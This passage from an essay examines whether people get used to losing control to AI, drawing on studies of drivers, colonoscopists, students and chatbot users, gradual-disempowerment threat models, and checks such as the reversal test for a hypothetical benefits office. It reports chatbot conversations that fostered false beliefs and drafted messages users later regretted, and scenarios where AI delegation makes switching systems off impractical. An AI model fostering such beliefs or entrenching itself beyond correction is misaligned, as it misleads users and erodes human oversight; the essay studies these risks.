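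Cars offer a cleaner test than coding agents because a car can stay the same while its driver's behavior changes. In a trial published in 2020 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT, 20 people each drove a test car for a month. Some of the cars could stay in lane and keep their distance from the car ahead, but the driver still had to watch the road. After a month with this system, drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

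The drivers had probably learned, correctly, that the car usually stayed in its lane. But they had to watch for the rare cases when it didn't, and a month without a crash is little evidence about those. The Institute reported in 2024 that it had found no convincing evidence that such systems prevent crashes. The study had only 20 drivers, so the size of the change is uncertain, but it is one of the few to follow the same people with the same machine.

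### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. The clinics used it on some days and not on others.

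In the three months before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused without it.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, offered another explanation in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

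The results on days with AI suggest that something else had also changed. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. In earlier trials, AI had raised the rate by about 8 percentage points on average, so it should have kept their rate up if they had only become worse at working alone. Either they had relaxed so much that the AI could not make up for it, or part of the decline came from the workload or the mix of patients.

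A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
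| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The two studies are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so doctors may relax while they expect help and recover once it is gone. AI had also made no clear difference to the experienced Norwegians, who may never have relied on it. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real decline, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one.

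*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 Japanese doctors. In procedures without AI, doctors who began with high detection rates kept improving, and those who began with low rates did not change significantly. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. But the study was not randomised, and invasive cancers are usually hard to miss, so the patients examined with and without AI may have differed.

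It is more likely than not that doctors look less carefully when they are used to having help, but there is little evidence so far that they lose the ability to look carefully.

### Never learning the skill

Beginners may have more to lose, because someone who always has help may never learn to do the work. In a study published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took without AI. They did not realise that they had learned less. The version that gave hints largely avoided this harm to learning.

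In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a similar result for 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar set of coding tools. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. People who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who just had it write the code.

AI help can also reduce persistence. In 2026, Grace Liu and colleagues reported experiments with 1,222 people. Those who used an AI assistant for about ten minutes and then worked on problems without it did worse, and were more likely to give up, than those who had worked alone throughout.

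Ten minutes is too short to lose a skill. The participants may instead have got used to quick answers, so that ordinary effort felt slow by comparison. That would be a shifting baseline for effort rather than for control. If so, it might also shift back quickly, but these experiments did not test that.

### Conversations that users liked at the time

People also ask AI systems to settle personal questions, where no test or exam will reveal a mistake. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot from one week in December 2025. They looked for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values.

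Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. Milder cases were more common in some areas. For example, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind.

In a separate set of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of positive ratings than average, for each of the three kinds of risk. Users may have liked being agreed with, or they may have wanted someone else to make a decision for them, which can be reasonable.

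The team found one group of about 50 conversations in which users had sent messages drafted by the chatbot to partners, relatives or people they were dating. Many then regretted it, saying things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations in which users had acted against their values in this way got much lower ratings than average.

Users who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept them, even after acting on them. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Their conversations still got above-average ratings, so a high rating is weak evidence that a conversation helped the user.

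Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so nobody knows how many users came to regret these conversations later. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in the chatbot, but the team did not follow individual users, and different people may have been leaving ratings by the end.

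### Did concern fall as use rose?

If people were simply getting used to AI, their concern should have fallen as they used it more. Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% |

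Concern about AI jumped as chatbots became widely known, then stayed level while use grew quickly. Pew found that the share of American adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in mid-2023 to 34% in early 2025. Gallup found that the share of workers who used AI at work at least a few times a year rose from 21% in 2023 to 45% in 2025.

Steady concern about AI is ambiguous in the same way as a steady rating of democracy. People whose standards had not changed might have become more worried as AI became much more capable between 2023 and 2025, or less worried because they found it useful.

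Another series of polls, by Gallup and Bentley University, however, found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, mostly because more people thought the harm and good were about equal. Both results can be right, since people can worry about where AI is heading while thinking it has done as much good as harm so far.

These polls are evidence against the idea that people stop worrying about AI once they use it, but they can't show whether those who started using it became less worried while others became more worried.

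### Going along without accepting it

In Pew's 2025 survey, about six in ten Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, and about as many felt they had little or none. People who want more control but feel they have little may keep using AI because they see no alternative, which researchers who study data collection call resignation.

In 2015, Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper surveyed 1,506 Americans about companies that track people online. Most (58%) agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and that they had come to accept having little. People who knew more about marketers' methods were more likely to accept a discount in exchange for their data, which suggests that ignorance of what companies do with the data isn't why people give it up. Draper and Turow later argued that companies encourage resignation, for example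 by making privacy policies hard to understand.

Resigned people and habituated people behave alike until someone offers them an easy way out. Apple did this in 2021, when it made iPhone apps ask for permission to track people across other companies' apps and websites. By most estimates, the majority refused. They had put up with tracking for years, but apparently not because they had stopped minding it. (Refusing took one tap, so it doesn't show that they minded very much.)

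Some people may be resigned to their own use of AI as well. EDUCAUSE Review's *GenAI and Creeping Cognitive Displacement Syndrome* (2026), an essay by a university teacher, describes students who know they depend on AI but feel unable to stop. One student felt "stupid" when trying to write without it. The essay has no data on how common this is. Students in that position have already noticed the loss and object to it, so warning them about it would not help much.

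### When is it reasonable to stop checking?

The same drop in checking can have different causes in different groups, and a different measurement would settle each case:

| Who | Most likely explanation | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced users who let a coding agent run | Partly good reasons, because the agent improved | Whether damage they failed to notice became rarer |
| Testers who approved a dangerous command | Not noticing | Whether they could describe the command afterwards |
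| Reviewers who approved more AI-written code | Either good reasons or no longer objecting | Bugs in the code they approved |
| Drivers who took their hands off the wheel | No longer minding a risk they knew about | How often they had to take over in time, and failed |
| Doctors who found fewer adenomas without AI | Not noticing, if AI caused the decline | Whether showing them their own results reversed it |
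| Students who learned less with a chatbot | Not noticing | Already settled: they thought they had learned as much |
| Chatbot users who adopted false beliefs | Not noticing | Their view of the conversation months later |
| People who want more control over AI but use it anyway | Resignation | Whether they leave when leaving is easy |

Trust is most clearly reasonable for Anthropic's staff, whose agent succeeded more often as they intervened less, and for developers who hand approvals to a checker that catches more than they do. In both cases, someone measured how well the replacement worked, whereas the drivers relied only on a run of uneventful trips.

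Code is also unusually easy to check. A programmer can run it, compare it with the previous version and undo a mistake. Anthropic points out that in other fields, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. The town with the housing-benefit software, for example, would have to examine cases by hand to learn how often the software was wrong. If residents and clerks came to trust it as readily as programmers trust a coding agent, they would probably have much less evidence to justify their trust.

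## Would habituation be stronger as decisions pass to AI systems?

The drivers, doctors and programmers in these studies each handed over one task. Nobody has studied a society that hands over most of its decisions, so the claim that it would get used to doing so rests on argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known version of that argument.

### Why people might miss the loss

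Kulveit and colleagues think economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens educated and productive, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. They call the influence that comes from being needed "implicit alignment". If AI systems did most of the work and the policing, people would lose this influence even if every law and election stayed in place.

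The paper argues that people may not realise how much this matters "because we have never seen its absence". American workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century, so nobody alive remembers an economy that could do without them.

This differs from a shifting baseline because most people never had a standard for how much their government needs them. The claim is also slightly overstated. Kulveit and colleagues themselves mention that states living on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. Anyone who compares such a state with its neighbours can see part of what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens.

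The paper also discusses whether people would notice what was happening and stop it, but it mostly covers the obstacles to stopping it. Companies that gained from replacing workers would spend some of the profits on influencing laws and public opinion. Firms and countries that held back would lose out to those that didn't. State support for everyone who had lost their job could also backfire, because people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. People could understand all of this and still fail to prevent it, so only part of the argument concerns habituation.

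Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes smaller harms that build up and weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her scenario for 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is almost everywhere, and people can no longer tell real news from fake. Then a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents, and market crashes, riots and wars follow.

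She compares this to a boiling frog, but people would almost certainly notice losing their jobs. They could miss how the harms combine, because the people who deal with privacy, security and unemployment each look at their own area. That is closer to Rasmussen's account of the Zeebrugge ferry than to a shifting baseline.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that humanity could lose control as many local delegations, often rational ones, compound. It also notes that control is relative. A council that buys benefit software may gain control over its budget while residents lose control over their claims, so the people who approve each step may not be the ones who lose control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts a similar process in companies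 and armies. Nobody means to surrender authority, but each delegation saves time or money, and eventually switching the systems off becomes impractical.

### Do the reasons for a stronger effect hold up?

Most of these steps bring a benefit, which may keep people from feeling a loss. Kulveit and colleagues describe a case in which people get richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. In the moving-baseline model, if control falls by 10 points a year, the benefits must be worth nearly 7 points a year to prevent any objection.

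That is a lot, and such benefits tend to level off. Once software decides a claim in seconds, residents won't notice if it gets any faster. Suppose the benefits are worth 8 points a year for three years and then stop growing, while control keeps falling by 10. People object in year 5, after losing half their control. Without the benefits, they would have objected in year 2, after losing a fifth. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple projection in which wages follow a similar path, rising while AI takes over some of the work and then collapsing before it has taken over all of it.

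A benefit can also turn out to be smaller than it looked, as it did at Klarna, a payments company. In 2024 Klarna reported that an AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, resolving routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for its staff. The company cut back on hiring. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and in 2025 Klarna began hiring people again. But there were still people who knew how to do the job, and Klarna's customers could leave, unlike residents with a housing-benefit claim, who can't take it to another council.

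Delegation also rarely breaks a rule. A leader who ignores a court commits an offence that opponents can identify and date, whereas a council that lets software sort applications has probably followed its own procedures. People should object less often when no rule is broken, as they did in Yeung's experiment, though most participants still voted at least once to remove a governor who had broken no democratic norms.

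Even when software causes clear harm, the total can stay hidden because each victim sees only their own case. Chin and colleagues recount that between 2013 and 2019 the Netherlands used software to flag welfare claimants as high-risk, in what became the childcare benefits scandal. Officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The families must have known something was wrong, but it took years for the public to learn how many there were. The delay came from scattered information, and there is no sign that the families got used to the accusations.

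The loss of skill is a better reason to expect a stronger effect. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) points out that supervising AI takes expertise, which may decline as people rely on AI. It cites a year-long study in which cancer specialists became more productive at first but gradually lost expertise. Chin and colleagues report that in one experiment by Grace Liu and colleagues, people who lost their AI assistant without warning solved 57% of the fraction problems, while people who had never had one solved 73%.

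Newcomers may never acquire the skill. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) warns of a generation that can operate the tools of science but can't question them. That would be generational amnesia about a skill, and it could happen quickly inside an organisation. If a fifth of a council's clerks leave each year, only about a third of those who decided claims by hand will remain after five years.

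People have worried before that technology would erode their abilities. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) recalls that Socrates feared writing would ruin people's memory, and that calculators did not destroy mathematicians, although it accepts that AI agents may be different in kind. Chin and colleagues add that few people can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, which no longer matters because we have matches. Most of the skills people lose to AI probably won't matter much either. The ability to recognise a bad decision is an exception, because without it people can't tell whether losing the other skills was a mistake.

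AI also increasingly chooses or writes the information people use to judge how things are going. Chin and colleagues describe a 2023 field experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed moved users' political attitudes to the right, and the shift persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that an AI adviser gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, so testing at launch whether any single answer could do much harm will miss the growing risk.

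But the same technology could help people remember. An AI assistant could find a 2019 benefit decision in seconds, while few residents would search an archive for it. The X experiment shows that a feed can change opinions, but it doesn't show that feeds make people accept AI. Governments that undermine democracy also pressure broadcasters, so this reason does little to set AI apart.

The lack of an agreed measure probably matters more. Kulveit and colleagues say that many institutions have no outside reference point for measuring human influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, and warns that people might not detect small decreases in their control of military systems until they have ceded authority. Political scientists regularly publish ratings of American democracy, but nobody publishes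 a similar figure for how many of its decisions a ministry could still make or overturn without its software.

### What if control falls by 10 points a year?

The strongest reason to expect a weaker effect is the speed at which people could lose control to AI systems. If control falls by 10 points a year, the gap between conditions and people's baseline is 10 points in year 1. In year 2 it reaches 0.8 × 10 + 10 = 18 points, which is above the threshold of 15. People therefore object in year 2, after losing 20 points.

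For such a fast decline to pass without objection, people's baselines would have to move much faster. Someone with the usual baseline in effect compares the present with five years ago. If the decline were 10 points a year, they would have to compare it with a year and a half ago, and at 30 points a year, with six months ago.

Baselines for control probably don't move that fast. Americans judged the weather against what it had been two to eight years earlier. People may get used to convenience more quickly, but that raises their standard for convenience without lowering their standard for control. They may remember that clerks used to decide their claims and still not want to go back to waiting six weeks for a decision.

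A fast loss could more easily pass unnoticed if people saw only part of it. At 10 points a year, they never object if they see no more than about a third of the loss. It is plausible that residents would see that little with the housing-benefit software. Those who appeal find out whether they can get a decision reversed, but they are much less likely to know whether the council can still choose the rules or whether anyone there can explain how the software applies them. If these three abilities count equally and residents see only one, they see a third of the loss, which is just too little to make them object.

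Unequal losses have the opposite effect. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, nearly 40% of jobs disappear over about a dozen years, which is roughly 3 percentage points a year. People in the model tolerate a steady loss of up to 3 points a year, so nobody would complain if everyone lost that much control. But in the scenario, about 3% of workers lose their jobs completely each year, and they will notice.

Fast change also leaves behind records and people who remember the old system. Two years after the council buys its software, about two-thirds of the original clerks are still there to describe how they used to work. Public debate helps too, but it tends to be about AI in general, so a resident may hear about AI every day without learning that it now decides housing claims.

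### Will people push back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks gradual scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described because they leave out conflict. Both Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, describe feedback that makes the loss of control worse, but hardly any that slows it down. Jedlička objects that this treats people as onlookers, when they would interpret what was happening, find allies and organise.

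The criticism is mostly fair. Kasirzadeh does mention citizens who resist surveillance, but in her account governments only respond by increasing it. The riots she describes start after the collapse has begun, too late to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation and protest, but mainly to explain why they may fail.

Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811–1812, and the Swing Riots of 1830–1834, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. More recent ones include hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data, and the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may organise better than the Luddites did.

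These examples show that people can object strongly to a new technology, but not how often they do. Machines replaced lift attendants and telephone operators with much less resistance. Jedlička also concedes that the direct effects of the early revolts were often short-lived. The Luddites lost even though they had not got used to power looms.

People may also push back through reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm described in 1966. When people feel that someone is threatening a freedom they value, they want to restore it. Jedlička expects reactance where AI systems watch people, tell them what to do or limit their choices. It should be much weaker where people adopt AI to save themselves trouble, since an assistant that drafts their emails doesn't feel like a threat to their freedom. Reactance therefore gives more reason to expect protest against AI policing than against most other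 uses.

Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt. As the economist Timur Kuran argued in 1989, people in an unpopular system often hide their discontent until they see others protest. A long quiet period would therefore not prove that they had accepted the system.

### Does dependence stop resistance before it starts?

An obvious reply to Jedlička is that people who depend on AI won't fight it. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models people who lose skill as they use AI. In the model, the loss harms them only when they stop using AI, and the harm is greater the longer they have used it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI infrastructure to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. Jedlička also expects the emergence of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on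 AI companies and who would defend AI systems against opponents.

Dependence explains why people might not act, but a clerk who can no longer assess a claim without the software may still resent it every day.

Timing matters as well. If change is fast, people object in year 2, before they have had long to lose their skills. If it is slow, they may have depended on AI for decades before anything provokes them. The skill-erosion model also includes a force that pushes people away from AI, because AI-assisted work becomes less distinctive as more people produce it. (It is a simulation, so it can't tell us how strong either force is in real life.)

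Dependence does not have to last either. Klarna, for example, went back to hiring people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that dependence and temporary delegation are not enough for permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

A better reply, from Kulveit and colleagues, is that people will lose their leverage. In 2023, Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI because studios could not yet make shows without them. A strike by people whose work AI can already do would cost their employer very little. Protests also become less effective if the state can use AI to predict and stop them.

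This is a serious reason to worry about losing control, but people without leverage could object as strongly as ever. The danger is greatest when habituation and lost leverage combine. Suppose residents can no longer get rid of the software once their control falls below 60 points. They still have time to act if they object after losing 20 points, but not if generous benefits keep them quiet until they have lost 50.

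### Is AI more like backsliding, or less?

| | Democratic backsliding | Handing decisions to AI | Does this make habituation stronger for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each step offers | Policies that one side wants | Speed or savings for many people | Yes |
| Who takes the steps | Usually one leader or party | Many firms, offices and users | Yes |
| Broken norms | Common | Rare | Yes |
| Measures of the total loss | Regular expert ratings | None agreed | Yes |
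| People who remember the old way | Most adults, for decades | Staff who may leave within a few years | Yes, inside organisations |
| Speed | Usually years | Possibly faster | No |
| Personal losses | Indirect for most citizens | Sudden for people who lose their jobs | No |
| How to undo it | Elections, while they are fair | Human work, while people can still do it | Unclear |

The most important of these differences is probably who takes the steps, because people can add up violations more easily when one leader commits them all. When many separate offices and firms hand over decisions, voters also can't remove whoever is responsible.

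Most of the rows marked "yes" are also reasons why people might not notice the loss, but weaker reasons to think they would see it clearly and stop minding. Old records and better measures should therefore help more with AI than with backsliding, where most people already know what the government has done.

Party loyalty explains much of people's tolerance of democratic backsliding, and so far AI has no equally strong counterpart. People could therefore tolerate decisions passing to AI less than they tolerate backsliding, even if habituation explains a larger share of that tolerance. That would change if Jedlička's loyalists and their opponents became the core of rival parties.

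### Which decisions are most at risk?

The effect should be strongest where people repeatedly approve the same kind of decision and rarely see a mistake. This is habituation in the strict sense, and the evidence on coding agents and code reviewers is consistent with it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that if AI agents ask for approval too often, people may start approving by rule of thumb and have authority in name only. It's about 80% likely that people get used to AI in this kind of work more readily than citizens get used to democratic backsliding.

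Habituation should also be fairly strong for administrative decisions that affect each person only occasionally, such as benefit claims, job applications and tax checks. Someone who applies for housing benefit twice in ten years has little chance to notice a trend. The same goes for news selection, since people rarely find out what a feed left out. In these cases, the problem would mostly be that people don't notice the change, and the evidence is thinner, so confidence of about 65% seems reasonable.

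Habituation should be weaker than in backsliding for jobs, policing and the use of force (about 70% confidence). People know when they have lost a job, and being watched or ordered about by a machine tends to provoke reactance. Habituation should also be weaker for any decision that goes wrong in public.

A case in South Korea shows that the public can still react strongly after insiders have become careless. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank", with a slogan that an AI tool had reportedly helped to write. According to Chin and colleagues, seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed off without opening the attachments. Someone reportedly added the slogan later without sending it back for approval. Customers organised a mass boycott, and the chief executive was fired.

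Society as a whole is only slightly more likely than not to get used to losing control to AI more readily than to losing democracy. A lot depends on how fast AI takes over visible work compared with invisible work. If many people lose their jobs first, they will have a reason to ask what else AI has taken over. If benefit offices, banks and ministries hand over their decisions first, people may not start asking until few staff can still explain how those decisions used to be made.

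## How can a society tell that its standard has moved, and hold it in place?

People who drop an old standard may be making a mistake or correcting one. In 1961, about 90% of doctors surveyed at a Chicago hospital said they generally would not tell patients about a cancer diagnosis. By the late 1970s, 97% of doctors in a similar survey preferred to tell them, and few people would want the old standard back. A fixed baseline such as the 1961 survey can show that a standard has moved, but not whether the new one is better.

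### Why later approval does not settle the matter

Asking people who live with a change whether they approve of it is an unreliable way to judge it, because people often come to want only what they can get. Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter first published in 1983, calls such wants adaptive preferences and illustrates them with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason for keeping them from him, though he would lose nothing if satisfying wants were all that mattered. In the extreme case, which the preface to Elster's book describes, people's wants adapt without limit, so whatever we do will satisfy them and their satisfaction can't help us decide what to do.

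Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few dismiss adaptive preferences altogether. Someone who injures a knee, gives up running and comes to love chess has adapted sensibly. Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and he separates the good from the bad by the person's own appraisal of them. Dorsey argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) that if these preferences are a problem, it can't be because they are adaptive. If Dorsey is right, we should look for some other fault, such as people not knowing what they have lost.

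Bruckner's criterion is hard to apply to a shifted baseline, because people's appraisals may have shifted along with their wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) faces the same difficulty when it proposes judging AI's influence on people partly by whether they still support the outcome in retrospect. That test would count against a chatbot whose users regretted the messages it had drafted for them, but it would not help in the fox's case, because he looks back and feels he missed nothing.

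Waiting longer before asking makes this worse. In the moving-baseline model with *a* = 0.2, a sudden loss of 40 points feels like 40 in the first year, 13 five years later and 4 after ten years. At a ten-year review, people would be almost content even if nothing had improved. AI may add to the problem, since a system that learns what people want can also change what they want. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that an AI system could pursue someone's stated goal while gradually making them less able to revise it.

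People's first reaction is not a reliable guide either. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe a survey of two groups of California electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price:

| | Chose the service they already had | Chose the other group's service |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with a reliable supply | 60.2% | 5.7% |
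| Customers with an unreliable supply | 58.3% | 5.8% |

Some may have had good reasons, since a household used to power cuts may own a generator. But nobody could tell from these answers which service was better. People who refuse a change at the start may be attached to what they have, and so may people who approve of it ten years later.

### Four checks

One way to avoid this problem is to ask people who encounter the change all at once. Suppose software decides housing benefit claims in one town and clerks still decide them in the next. Researchers could describe both systems to residents of both towns, including how long decisions take and how often they are wrong. If residents of each town prefer their own system, habit probably explains the answers. If both groups prefer the clerks, the first town's acceptance of the software looks like a mistake or resignation. If both prefer the software,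 that acceptance looks justified.

A society can also compare newcomers with veterans, but what the comparison shows depends on where the newcomers come from. School-leavers who join the office have no earlier state to remember, so if they accept errors that veterans notice, the cause may be generational amnesia. Clerks from another office bring its standard with them. If they are shocked by something the veterans no longer mention, the veterans have probably got used to it.

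A third check is whether harm persists after people stop commenting on it, as bad moods did in the study of weather tweets. Suppose complaints about benefit decisions halve. If wrongful refusals have halved too, the office has improved. If they have doubled, there are only a quarter as many complaints for each wrongful refusal. (That still doesn't prove habituation, because claimants may not know that the refusal was wrong, or may have given up on complaining.)

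The fourth check is the reversal test, which Bostrom and Ord devised to assess objections to enhancing human intelligence. It applies to people who think that raising some quantity would make things worse. If they think that lowering it would also make things worse, they should explain why the present level is the best one. That would be a coincidence, because most possible levels are not the best.

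Suppose that software now decides 80% of claims, and officials oppose both lowering the share to 60% and raising it to 100%. They may have a good reason. Bostrom and Ord accept that the cost of switching can justify staying put, as it may for Americans who still use miles and pounds, and that the risk of a bad result can too. An official could reasonably say that the other 20% are the complicated claims, which the software often gets wrong. Custom alone would not be a good reason, particularly if the arrangement is only two years old.

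Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord thought and that they overlooked one way of meeting its challenge. The test also can't detect bias in an official who always favours more automation, because that official doesn't think the present level is best. Bostrom and Ord point out that the test gives a less definite result for large changes, so the office would learn more by applying it to each step than to the total change.

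They also proposed a double reversal test. Suppose the supplier is about to release a version of the software that no longer gives reasons for its decisions. Would the office train extra clerks to make up for this? If so, suppose the reasons come back two years later. Would the office then get rid of the extra clerks? If not, it seems to value the extra control for its own sake, which is a reason to train the clerks now. This reason isn't conclusive, because the office might keep the clerks only because it had already paid to train them.

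### A benefits office in five steps

Suppose the office moves from clerks deciding every claim to software deciding them all. Before the first step, it starts recording the share of decisions that a person can explain, overturn and make without the system. The percentages below are invented:

| Step | What the software does | Explain | Overturn | Make without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafts the letter after a clerk decides | 98% | 100% | 95% |
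| 2 | Recommends a decision, which a clerk accepts or rejects | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| 3 | Approves simple claims, while clerks decide the rest | 78% | 85% | 75% |
| 4 | Decides every claim, but a clerk has a week to step in | 60% | 65% | 55% |
| 5 | Decides every claim, and clerks see only appeals | 40% | 45% | 30% |

No step lowers any measure by more than 25 points, so a manager who compares each step with the one before, and objects only to larger drops, would approve all five. A manager who had decided at step 1 that no share should fall below 70% would stop before step 4.

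The office could measure the first share by picking decisions at random and asking a clerk who hasn't seen the file to explain each one to a colleague, who checks the explanation against the rules. It could measure the third by having clerks decide a sample of new claims with the software switched off and having an experienced panel check the results. If the true share is about 80%, a sample of 100 decisions gives a margin of error of 8 points, which is too wide to reveal a small decline. A sample of 400 would reduce the margin to 4 points.

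The office would have to design much of this itself. In March 2026 the US standards agency NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review based on three workshops and 87 papers. The review found that best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI after its release are still at an early stage, and it lists how often to check among the open questions.

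The second share, decisions that a person can overturn, is the easiest to get wrong, because the legal power to overturn a decision is not enough. In 2014 Poland's job centres introduced a scoring system that used 24 pieces of information to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. Officially the system only advised the clerks, as at step 2. But AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics showing that clerks overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases. The main reason they rarely did so was lack of time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors. In many places the computer's decision was in practice final, as at step 4.

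The software's accuracy is unlikely to explain the low override rate, since 44% of the centres said the scoring was useless in their daily work and 80% thought it should change. Habituation doesn't seem to explain it either, because the clerks knew what was wrong with the system. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) found that policy, organisation, professional norms and the technology all shaped how well staff could oversee the same system. A benefits office should therefore count a decision as one a clerk can overturn only if the clerk has the time and information to do so and won't suffer for it.

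Suppose the office has reached step 5. Decisions take two days instead of six weeks, complaints have halved, and 80% of residents approve. The four checks could give a mixed result. Residents of both towns might prefer the software because it is fast. But a recheck of old cases might show that wrongful refusals had risen from 2% to 4% of claims, and veteran clerks might find errors that new ones miss. Residents would then have a good reason to accept fast decisions, but not decisions that nobody can correct. The office could keep the software and put clerks back on refusals.

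Managers' own preference for the software needs checking too. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "preference inversion" for people who want to keep delegating a task, can no longer do it adequately without help, and deny or play down the loss. All three conditions must be present. This suggests asking managers what share of claims the clerks could still decide unaided, then comparing their guess with the measured share. If they guess 80% and the measured share is 30%, they don't know what the office has given up. If they guess 30% and still prefer the software, they may be delegating rationally, or they may prefer it only because there is no way back.

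Nobody has yet tested Margondai and colleagues' theory, but the situation it describes is real. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Britain's benefits department was testing an AI model that picks claims for review, and that the department said staff would make all the decisions. That puts the department near the start of the table, when it is still easy to measure how well staff manage without the system.

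### Making slow change visible

Researchers have tested some ways to make people notice gradual change. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Liu, Snell and colleagues showed 799 Americans a graph about a fictional town with cold winters. Half saw the average winter temperature for each year from 1939 to 2019. The other half saw only whether the town's lake froze each year. The researchers matched the graphs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

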